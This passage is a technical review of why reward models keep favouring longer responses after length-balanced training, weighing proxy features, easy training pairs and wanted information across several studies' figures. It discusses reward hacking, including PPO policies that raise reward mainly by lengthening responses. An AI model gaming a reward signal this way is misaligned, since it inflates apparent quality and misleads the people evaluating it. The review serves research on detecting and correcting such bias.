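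In at least one printed pair, the chosen response is more specific but not longer. A user wants suggestions for nacho chips. The chosen response names two brands, Tostitos and Doritos, in about 20 words. The rejected response is slightly longer but names no brands, saying only that there are many possibilities and recommending the App Store. If pairs like this are common, people prefer the more detailed response at any length, and balancing the data by length would not weaken this pattern. The reward model would learn to reward specifics, and it would still tend to favour longer responses because new responses with more specifics would usually be longer.

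Other pairs don't fit. For the same nacho question, the smaller of the two LLaMA models produced "What is your purpose?" as the chosen response, while the rejected one at least mentioned nacho chips. In another pair, about *Gone Girl*, the response with more items was rejected. It lists more than twenty film titles, while the chosen one attempts a synopsis. Across all ten printed helpfulness pairs, the chosen response is longer in five and shorter in four, and in one pair both have two words. Ten pairs are far too few to establish how often the more detailed response is chosen.

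The idea that detail explains the preference for longer responses on RLCD is therefore a hypothesis, which Singhal and colleagues did not test. In explaining the length preference that remains after balancing, they emphasise pairs that are easy to learn.

Reported accuracies give this explanation some indirect support. Yang and colleagues tested their preference models on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness and got 64.4% right, or 66.7% when the larger LLaMA-30B had written the training responses. The reward model that Singhal's group trained got 80% right on held-out RLCD pairs. The comparison is rough, because the models and test sets differ and human labels are noisy. But the gap is what one would expect if RLCD's labels followed a pattern that is easy to learn and only partly matches human judgement.

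A policy trained on these pairs also writes as the hypothesis would predict. Before RLCD training, LLaMA-7B was asked what Thomas Edison invented and answered "An alkaline battery." After training, it wrote more than 100 words that covered the light bulb, five other inventions and several dates. However, the reward model learned from pairs that were not balanced for length, so the longer answer could equally reflect a reward for length itself.

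A researcher could test the hypothesis without training a model. Yang's group published the simulated pairs, so the researcher could balance them for length, count the specific facts in each response, and check whether the preferred response contains more of them at each length difference.

### Length, detail and structure in preference data

The explanation also requires the proxies to rise with length. Zhao and colleagues note in their discussion of limitations that people often favour more detailed responses, which tend to be longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, suggests that these models favour length because it goes with comprehensiveness in the training data, and lists because structured responses are overrepresented among those that annotators prefer. These are conjectures about causes rather than measured results.

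Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted features in four large collections of preference pairs. (This is a different group from the one that balanced pairs when selecting data.) The average lengths, in words, were as follows:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 167 | 140 | +19% |
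| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | +20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | +13% |

They also found that both people and GPT-4 prefer responses with bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback. They suggest this is because GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback response on specific qualities, such as truthfulness, and the labels were derived from those ratings. If so, how strongly a proxy is linked to the label depends on how the labels were made, and balancing length would work better on some datasets than on others.

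These figures show that preferred responses are both longer and more heavily formatted, but not that the longer response in a pair is usually the one with the list. Both features can be more common among preferred responses without being correlated with each other, and the example above depends on the longer response having the list in 75 of 100 pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* therefore supports the link between structure and the label more than the link between structure and length.

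The same study shows that a reward model can learn a proxy from very few examples. The researchers removed every pair with lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses were identical except for a list, the model preferred the one with the list 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same text without it. Adding about 100 such pairs (0.14%) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so a link of the same size would be harder to learn from them. But a balanced dataset contains thousands of pairs, so a fairly weak link between structure and winning might be enough to teach the model to prefer structure.

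One of their results fits this explanation less well. A reward model trained without any bold text still preferred bold 57.5% of the time, although with 200 test pairs this is only just outside the range of chance. If the preference is real, a reward model can favour a feature that had no link to the label in its training pairs, perhaps because of what the underlying language model learned earlier.

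There is less evidence on how detail relates to length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a weak positive relationship between a response's length and its semantic similarity score in human preference data, with a lot of scatter, especially among short responses. A relationship that weak couldn't explain much of a preference for length.

The clearest measurements come from rubric-based reinforcement learning, where a list of weighted criteria for each prompt replaces the reward model. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions. They sorted 12,956 criteria into two broad kinds. Presence-based criteria test whether a response includes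 something, for example "Lists at least three symptoms of X", while absence-based criteria test whether it avoids something, such as an incorrect statement.

They then took 500 prompts at eight points during training and correlated the share of criteria met with response length. To remove differences between prompts, they first subtracted each prompt's average. The correlations with the number of factual claims come from 200 of the prompts.

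| Kind of criterion | Share of total weight | Correlation with length | Correlation with number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
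| All absence-based | 8.6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Whole rubric | 100% | 0.51 | 0.42 |

No criterion in these categories asks for a long response, but the overall rubric score has a correlation of 0.51 with length. As in the linear formula, a score that mostly rewards inclusion rises with length even when length itself has no weight. If reward models learn something like "does the response include X" from preference pairs, their scores should also rise with length.

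The figure deserves less weight because the correlations compare responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, not several responses from one policy. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The near-zero result for absence-based criteria is also weaker evidence, because the share met hardly changed (51.6% before and 49.6% after). Mahmoud and colleagues describe the results as correlational and don't claim to show causation.

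### How close the link would have to be

The RLCD result also puts a limit on the explanation. Suppose that a reward model's score consists of a reward for detail plus other parts that are unrelated to both detail and length. The correlation between score and length is then a product:

$$\mathrm{corr}(R, L) = \mathrm{corr}(R, f) \times \mathrm{corr}(f, L)$$

After balancing, reward scores on RLCD still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. For detail to explain this, its own correlation with length among responses to the same prompt would have to be at least 0.62, even if the scores reflected only detail. If detail accounted for half of the variation in scores, that correlation would have to be about 0.88. Both figures are higher than any in the rubric study, where all the presence-based criteria together reached 0.53.

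The link could well be closer on RLCD because its responses are short. A 45-token response has room for only one or two facts, so adding another makes it noticeably longer, while a medical answer of several thousand characters can replace a sentence of padding with a fact and get no longer. The effects of several proxies could also add up. If neither is the case, the reward model must have given some weight to length itself, and proxies can explain only part of the length preference that remained after balancing.

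Stack is harder to explain this way, because balancing removed the preference for length there even though detail presumably takes words in technical answers too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may offer other features that are easy to learn and don't depend on length. One could be whether an answer addresses the error in someone's code. Alternatively, the model may have learned the correction for length that the 100-pair example calls for. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities, because they measured the correlation with length but not with other features. Editing responses to change one feature while holding the others fixed could separate them.

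## Explanation two: the model leans on the pairs it finds easy

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the length preference survives balancing because a reward model can't learn much from most preference pairs. They think a small set of easy pairs ends up shaping its scores, and that the longer response is usually the preferred one in those pairs. To test this, they tracked the reward model's predictions during training.

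### Confidence over five epochs

They trained a reward model on each dataset for five epochs (full passes through the data), whereas the models in their main experiments usually got one or two. In each epoch they recorded how far the chosen response in each training pair scored above the rejected one. A pair's confidence is the average of that gap over epochs 2 to 5:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\big[R_e(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R_e(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

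Here $R_e$ is the reward model in epoch $e$. The average excludes the first epoch, which is noisy. Easy pairs have a large positive average. A large negative average means the model keeps preferring the wrong response by a wide margin.

The model's confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs on all three datasets, even though it had seen each pair several times. The researchers grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated length-heuristic agreement in each group. Agreement rose steadily with confidence. The longer response had usually won in the pairs the model got confidently right, while most of its confident errors came from favouring the longer response when the shorter one had won. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where PPO had raised the score almost entirely by making responses longer.

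Any reward model whose scores rise with length would produce this pattern, so it isn't strong evidence for this explanation. If a model scored responses by length alone, every pair with a longer winner would have positive confidence and every pair with a shorter winner would have negative confidence. A model that counts list items would produce a weaker version. The bins therefore mostly restate the length correlation, and add only that so many pairs have confidence near zero. Singhal and colleagues also don't mention balancing the pairs for this analysis, so it is weak evidence about what happens after balancing.

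Their appendix has two further checks. When they removed the middle of the confidence range and trained on the rest, the overall pattern of confidence kept the same shape. They take this to mean that the few remaining pairs have an "intrinsic tendency" to make the model learn the length correlation. When they instead removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the model's confidence clustered more tightly around zero, as it does on WebGPT, and they conclude that removing those pairs made the problem worse. However, both checks plot average confidence against its variance over the epochs and don't measure length, so the link to length is their interpretation.

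Confidence-based truncation is a more direct test because it drops the most confident pairs, and most of the length correlation on RLCD remained afterwards. If a distinct set of easy pairs caused the preference for longer responses, dropping them should have reduced the correlation more. Some pairs will always be the easiest of those that remain, and the model could lean on those instead. But the explanation would then be about easy features, which are present throughout the data, and a developer can't remove them by deleting pairs.

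One observation supports the idea that easy features compete. Random-pairing augmentation lowered the length correlation on all three datasets, and the added pairs formed a separate group with high confidence. Giving the model another easy feature to learn, relevance to the prompt, may have made its score depend less on length.

### What balancing does to easy pairs

A pair's effect on a training update is scaled by $1 - \sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. At the start of training, every gap is near zero, so this factor is about 0.50 for all pairs. Easy pairs matter because they push the weights in the same direction, so a feature that favours the chosen response in most pairs gains weight quickly, while opposing pushes cancel. The factor for easy pairs soon falls, reaching 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2 points.

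Yamamoto and Kawahara use this cancellation deliberately in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026). In their data, many rejected responses are factually correct and differ from the chosen ones only in style. They reverse the label on those pairs and give them a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. If 2 pairs in 5 have a factual difference, the weight is 2/3 and the pulls towards style add up to $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. They prove that the pulls cancel at the start of training, and they limit how far training goes so that the pulls still roughly cancel later.

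At the start of training on length-balanced data, pairs that favour the longer response and pairs that favour the shorter one have opposite effects on the weight the model gives to length, and these effects cancel. Length is therefore no longer an easy feature to learn, and this explanation by itself predicts that the length preference should disappear. For some of it to survive, another cue has to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

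Suppose there are 80 balanced pairs with the same length gap, 40 won by the longer response and 40 by the shorter. In 30 of the pairs that the shorter response wins, the longer one obviously repeats itself. The reward model learns to penalise repetition, and those 30 pairs soon have little effect on training. In the other 50 pairs, the longer response wins 40 times, so the loss is lowest when the longer response scores $\ln(40/10) = 1.39$ higher. The model has learned to reward length, even though length didn't predict the label across the 80 pairs. Among new responses that don't repeat themselves, the longest would score highest.

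The direction of the length bias depends on whether the obvious faults are in the short or the long responses. If the 30 easy pairs were ones in which a short, evasive answer lost, the shorter response would win 40 of the remaining 50 and the model would learn to penalize length. RLCD kept a strong preference for longer responses, so this explanation holds only if the obvious faults there are mostly in long rejected responses. No one seems to have checked this. A sufficient test would be to set aside the balanced pairs that the trained model ranks confidently and see whether the longer response wins more than half of the rest.

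Something similar occurs in reward models that judge text about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines POVID, a dataset in which the chosen response is longer in only 31.5% of pairs. Reward models trained on it learned to associate descriptions irrelevant to the question with bad responses, instead of comparing the text with the image.

### Giving the easy signal to a second model

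If easy features keep a reward model from learning the others, a developer could have a second model learn the easy ones. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, do this with a product of experts, a method that multiplies the predictions of several models. They train two reward models together on the same pairs. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. The noise should obscure the meaning but leave crude features such as length detectable. After training, they discard the bias-only expert and run PPO with the main one.

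In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying the two experts' odds means adding their score gaps. If the bias-only expert already ranks a pair correctly by 2 points, that pair pulls on the main expert with a strength of only 0.12. When the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs, a bias-only expert that learns this rate scores the longer response $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ higher. The 60 pairs then pull the main expert towards length with a strength of 0.4 each, and the other 40 pull it away with 0.6 each. Each side totals 24, so the method balances the data without deleting any pairs. It could also go further than length balancing, because the bias-only expert isn't restricted to length and can absorb other easy cues.

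Shen and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data with three starting models: BLOOMZ, LLaMA, and Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The correlations are Pearson coefficients between score and length, apparently pooled over prompts. The lengths are averages. Their unit is unstated but probably isn't tokens, since several exceed the 512-token cap.

| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, two experts | Length before PPO | Length after PPO, ordinary | Length after PPO, two experts |
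|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.22 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.15 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correlation fell by between a sixth and a quarter, but the growth in Alpaca's responses fell by more than half. When Shen and colleagues ran PPO with the bias-only expert alone, Alpaca's responses had an average length of 684, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. This fits the idea that the ordinary model favours longer responses largely because of easy cues.

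Other results cast doubt on whether the two experts learned different things. The researchers varied the experts' size from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the bias-only expert's accuracy was always within a percentage point of the main expert's. At the smallest size, the bias-only expert was right 56.4% of the time, close to the 58% that the longer-wins rule gets on Anthropic's data. At the largest, it was right 66.7% of the time and the main expert 67.5%. A bias-only expert that accurate has probably learned much more than length, despite the noise.

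These results date from 2023 and come from training pairs that were not balanced for length, so they concern length preference in general. Easy cues seem to contribute to part of that preference. Shen and colleagues say that the method may not remove it completely.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried the product of experts on newer Llama models, where it did only moderately well. They trained two policies and averaged each one's accuracy over nine benchmarks. With the product of experts, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for one policy and 2.2 for the other, compared with 0.5 and 1.3 with a popular open reward model that has no length correction.

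### Work from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues also report the most relevant recent evidence for the easy-feature explanation. In their training pairs, the chosen response was on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected one. An ordinary reward model trained on those pairs still gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. Their correction penalizes the model when the longer response can be identified from its internal representation, and it lowered the correlation only to 0.47. They blame the Bradley–Terry objective for making the model learn simple patterns too readily.

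The length preference could have other causes. A few very long rejected responses can reduce how much longer chosen responses are on average, even when the longer response wins most pairs. The reward model was also trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which may already have favoured length. And if the better responses in RM-Bench tend to be longer, some correlation between reward and length is justified. After RLCD, this is a second case of a length preference that a simple imbalance doesn't obviously explain.

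*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares how strongly surface features correlate with human preferences and with reward models' preferences, and finds that the models often rely on these features more than people do. We would expect this if easy features gain more weight than the labels justify.

Research on image classifiers and toy networks supports the idea that networks learn some features sooner than others. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a classifier meant to recognize birds learns the background much faster than the bird. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small network, a simple misleading feature can suppress a harder, correct one. But these results concern features that predict the label in training, and balancing is meant to stop length from doing so. *Shortcut Features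 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learns a shortcut less readily when the shortcut is less correlated with the correct label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) likewise describes learning as a trade-off between how simple a feature is and how well it predicts. If either account is right, a network should not keep relying on a feature that predicts nothing just because the feature is simple.

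Reward models do not always learn to favour longer responses. *One Bias After Another* reports a length bias in every reward model tested, but some of the models favoured shorter responses.

There is also some evidence that easy pairs do little harm. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts Anthropic's dialogue pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust, and a policy did better when its reward model was trained on only the robust pairs than when it was trained on all of them. If robust pairs are roughly the ones a reward model learns easily, concentrating on them helped. But the comparison is of policy quality, and a policy can improve while its responses get longer.

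### A rival to the proxy explanation, or part of it?

A reward model can come to rely on an unwanted feature even without easy pairs. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows this for DPO when the score is a weighted sum of features, where the loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. A feature can gain weight because it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or because it is correlated with a feature that does. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) points out that both causes depend only on the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

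It matters which way this reliance points after balancing. Let $\mu_f$ be the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in a proxy $f$, such as detail, and let $\Sigma$ contain the averages of the squared differences and of their products. Length now has an average difference of zero. While score gaps are small, the loss is approximately quadratic, and minimizing it gives

$$w_f \approx \frac{2\,\mu_f\,\Sigma_{LL}}{\Sigma_{ff}\Sigma_{LL} - \Sigma_{fL}^2}, \qquad w_L \approx -\frac{2\,\mu_f\,\Sigma_{fL}}{\Sigma_{ff}\Sigma_{LL} - \Sigma_{fL}^2}$$

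If detailed responses win more often and tend to be longer, the weight on length is negative, as in the earlier 100-pair example. The proxy explanation is incomplete without a reason why this penalty stays too small.

Training order could be that reason. In the first step, detail gains weight because its average differs between preferred and rejected responses, while length gains none. A pull against length appears only once detail has some weight, and it starts small, so one or two epochs may be too few for it to catch up. The useful part of Singhal's explanation, that a reward model learns some things earlier than others, supplements the proxy explanation more than it competes with it. Easy pairs are a competing explanation only in cases like the 80-pair example, where the model learns to reward length itself.

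This explanation has a weakness, which is that length may be so easy to learn that the correction comes early. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that language models shown a few labelled examples pick up length differences between classes as small as 3 tokens. If reward models are as sensitive, they should learn the length penalty quickly. Training a reward model for longer on the balanced RLCD pairs would help test this, because a late correction should lower the correlation between length and reward with each epoch. Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs to measure confidence, but report no length correlations for those models.

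## Explanation three: part of the remaining preference tracks wanted information

Some of the length preference that remains after balancing may be correct, because some longer responses contain more of the information the user wants. Someone who asks for the symptoms of appendicitis is better served by six symptoms than by two, and listing six takes more words. An accurate reward model will therefore score longer responses higher on prompts like this.

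This explanation has the same mechanism as the proxy explanation. The two differ on whether detail is part of quality or only correlated with it. If detail is part of quality, even a perfect reward model's scores would correlate positively with length among responses to the same prompt, and pushing that correlation to zero would make the model worse.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if knowing it does not change the expected true quality of a response once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Length can be spurious in this sense and still correlate strongly with quality, because the number of relevant symptoms accounts for the whole correlation. But if the list leaves out that number, length will count as relevant.

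### How much length preference the labels could justify

A rough calculation shows how large a legitimate correlation could be. Suppose that the labels always mark the better response, and that the differences in quality and length between two responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The longer response then wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

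We can run this backwards from the length-heuristic agreement that Singhal and colleagues measured, and compare the result with the correlations of their reward models:

| Dataset | Longer response wins | Correlation this implies | Reward model, unchanged pairs | Reward model, balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

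If the labels are right, the scores of all three ordinary reward models correlated with length far more strongly than quality warranted. Balancing then overcorrected on WebGPT and Stack, leaving those models with too little preference for length. On RLCD, quality could justify up to about two thirds of the remaining correlation.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Mislabelled pairs pull agreement towards 50%, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If about one RLCD label in five were wrong, an agreement of 63.1% would fit a true correlation of 0.62, and all of the remaining length preference could be legitimate. That error rate is plausible for labels that nobody checked. But if whoever chose the responses liked long ones for their length, the implied correlations are too high.

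### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters to a judge mainly because longer responses contain more information. The paper came out in conference proceedings in 2025. They split the quality $Q$ of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, as an annotator $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

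$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy. It rises with length.

To test the split, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions under altered prompts, then had it judge each set of answers against its ordinary ones. One group of prompts changed desirability while keeping entropy as constant as possible, for example by asking for biased, illogical or toxic answers, or for long answers full of trivia. The answers to each of these prompts won well under half of their comparisons. They also tested three copies of the ordinary answer pasted together, which triples the length without adding information, and this too won less than half the time.

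A second group of prompts changed the amount of information but not desirability. Twenty-five people from the tech industry also judged the answers. In the table, an ordinary GPT-4 answer would win 50% of the time by definition. The last column is from a version of the test in which the comparison answer is about as long as the one being tested.

| GPT-4's instructions | GPT-4 judging | People judging | People judging, similar lengths |
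|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People penalised the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. Matching the lengths reduced the differences but didn't remove them, so people probably liked the detailed answers partly for reasons other than length.

Longer answers won more often only up to a point. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in different word ranges, the win rate rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although the entropy was still rising. They attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency, but they never measure desirability on its own. Any answer that has more information and still loses can be called less desirable, so the decomposition is hard to refute.

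The pasted answers are the better test because they separate length from information, and their results depended on the judge. The findings with Llama-3-70B as the judge matched those with GPT-4, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B gave the pasted answers a markedly higher win rate. Many of the reward models in this literature start from language models about the size of Llama-3-8B, so they may judge more like it than like Llama-3-70B.

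All of this concerns language models acting as judges, which read two answers and pick one by following instructions. Trained reward models may behave differently. Hu and colleagues ran ten of them on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed answers highest, with averages of 1.16 for concise, 3.23 for ordinary and 4.09 for detailed. But they report no reward-model scores for the pasted answers, so a preference for information and a preference for length would explain the ordering equally well.

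### Prompts on which length counts

Extra information improves a response only if the user wants it. In one of Hu's examples, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer several hundred words long, while people preferred the short one. A correct reward model would therefore give credit for length on some prompts and not on others.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make this argument about reward models. They call a prompt length-sensitive if users typically want a longer, more detailed response, and length-neutral if they want a direct one. "Explain to me like I'm five" is their example of a length-sensitive prompt, and a question about what makes garlic spicy is an example of a length-neutral one.

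They trained four reward models on WebGPT, all starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from LLaMA 2. The first used the unchanged pairs, and the second used pairs balanced in bins of 10 tokens, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The third used ODIN, which has separate outputs for length and quality, and the fourth used their own adaptive method. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings. The last column is calculated from the two failure rates, assuming the longer response won 55.7% of pairs.

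| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral | Prefers the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pairs | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | about 73% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | about 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | about 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | about 59% |

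Balancing and ODIN both removed the correlation, but they lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and more than doubled the failures on length-sensitive pairs. Bu and colleagues conclude that these methods overcorrect. The last column seems to support this conclusion, because the ordinary reward model favoured the longer response far more often than the annotators did, while the balanced model favoured it somewhat less often than the annotators.

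However, the failure rates are weaker evidence than they look. Bu and colleagues called a pair length-neutral if the chosen response was the shorter one and length-sensitive otherwise, without sorting prompts by what users want. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore never fail on length-sensitive pairs and always fail on length-neutral ones. Any repair that makes a model favour length less will raise the first failure rate and lower the second, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

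Averaging each model's two failure rates and subtracting the result from 100% gives the accuracy it would have on a test in which longer and shorter responses won equally often. The ordinary model would get 58.2% and the balanced one 59.2%, so balancing did not hurt the model's ability to tell a good long response from a bad one. Its accuracy on the actual test fell because the test pairs still favour longer responses, as they did in Singhal's experiment. Whether this is a real loss depends on why longer responses win more often, which is the question the experiment was supposed to answer.

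Singhal's 2023 balanced reward model for WebGPT was hardly better than chance, so the disappearance of its length preference meant little. Bu's balanced model was wrong on fewer than half the pairs in both groups, which shows that a reward model can lose its length preference on WebGPT and still predict preferences better than chance.

### The adaptive remedy

Bu and colleagues' own method keeps a length reward and lets the prompt decide how much it counts. The score has three learned parts:

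$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is a quality score, $\ell$ is a length score, and $p$ is a weight that depends only on the prompt. Extra terms in the loss push the correlation between $q$ and length towards zero, increase the correlation between $\ell$ and length, and keep the weight vectors for the two scores orthogonal. If $p$ is large for a request to explain something and near zero for a factual question, extra length raises the score only for the request to explain.

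The adaptive model had the highest accuracy on WebGPT. In four further tests, which used two other datasets and two other starting models, it beat the balanced model every time but the ordinary reward model only once. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, for example, it got 63.3%, compared with 61.0% for the balanced model and 64.5% for the ordinary one. Its advantage in the table above is also smaller than a correlation of −0.02 would imply, because it still picked the longer response in about 59% of pairs. The correlation probably pools all the prompts, so it can miss a length preference within a prompt.

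The effect of balancing on accuracy varied a lot across these tests. On technical answers from Stack, the balanced model was 6.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the two were about equally accurate, at 63.3% and 63.4%. If length carried much wanted information in those dialogues, removing it should have lowered accuracy, though balancing only reduced the model's correlation with length there from 0.66 to 0.32.

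Finally, they trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each policy's responses with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Lengths are averages, probably in tokens.

| Policy | Length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
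| Unchanged pairs (the opponent) | 261 | – | – | – |

The balanced policy clearly lost overall, and by a wider margin on the length-sensitive prompts (20% wins, 56% losses) than on the others (30% and 34%). These results are better evidence for the explanation than the failure rates, because the policies wrote new responses and GPT-4o had no access to the labels. But GPT-4o may favour longer responses too. The sample also seems small, since every percentage within the two groups is a multiple of 2, which suggests about 50 prompts in each. With 100 prompts in all, the adaptive policy's lead of 37 wins to 28 losses could easily be due to chance, but the balanced policy's deficit of 25 wins to 45 losses probably isn't.

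### A preference that ignores the prompt

If a reward model favours longer responses because users want the information in them, its preference should depend on what the users asked. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on six reward models they had trained on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and rated. They replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation.

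Accuracy hardly changed. One model got 63.9% with the right prompts, 64.1% with empty ones and 64.4% with wrong ones. Each of the six models kept the same preferred response in 85% to 92% of pairs. Scores also rose with response length in all three conditions. Judging by the steps between the percentages, the test set has fewer than 400 pairs, so small differences between conditions are noise. But the overall pattern is hard to explain if the models check whether a response contains what the user asked for.

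When a user states the wanted length, length is part of quality. In a second test, Cai and colleagues made pairs in which both responses answered the question but only one met a stated word limit. The ordinary reward models favoured longer responses in general, but they picked the response that met the limit only about half the time, no better than chance.

These models were trained on pairs in which the longer response usually won (it won 59.8% of the time in the test set), so their behaviour reflects an ordinary length preference rather than one that remains after balancing. A model trained on balanced pairs might rely more on the prompt, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on one.

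The remedy of Cai and colleagues is response-conditioned modelling, which compares two prompts for the same response instead of two responses to the same prompt. They take a chosen response and add a length limit to the prompt that the response breaks, such as "50 words or less" for a response of 200 words. The reward model should score this response lower under the new prompt than under the original. They then take a rejected response and add a limit that it meets, and here the score should be higher. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two altered prompts, the loss is

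$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x_1,y_{\text{chosen}})\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(R(x_2,y_{\text{rejected}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two comparisons. Both sides of each comparison contain the same text, so length alone never identifies the winner. What identifies it is whether the length fits the request. The developer adds these comparisons to the ordinary pairs.

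To measure quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning. The ordinary models judged 54% to 61% of the rewritten pairs correctly, and the response-conditioned ones 70% to 73%. In a PPO run with the 7-billion-parameter reward models, average response length fell from 597 to 277 while the win rate against the starting policy rose from 40.3% to 49.3%.

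Here the policy that wrote less did better, whereas Bu's balanced policy wrote less and did worse. A policy that averages 597 may have more padding to lose than one that averages 261. Cai's method also keeps length as a factor, but only where the user explicitly asks for it. It doesn't teach the model that a question about symptoms calls for a full list.

### Annotators who like length

All the evidence that relies on labels is open to the objection that annotators may prefer length itself, perhaps because a long response looks like more work. A reward model that learned this preference would agree with them more often, but that agreement couldn't show that length is informative.

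Several studies suggest that people do have a taste for length itself. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions are systematically longer, even when they are no better on safety-critical criteria. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, people preferred longer answers slightly more than language-model judges did, and the preference weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators prefer longer responses up to the point where repetition becomes a problem. That last result also fits the explanation that people want the extra information, because people responding to length alone wouldn't mind repetition.

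The best evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang who introduced RLCD), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by the prompt. Practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers might have been responding to either quality or length.

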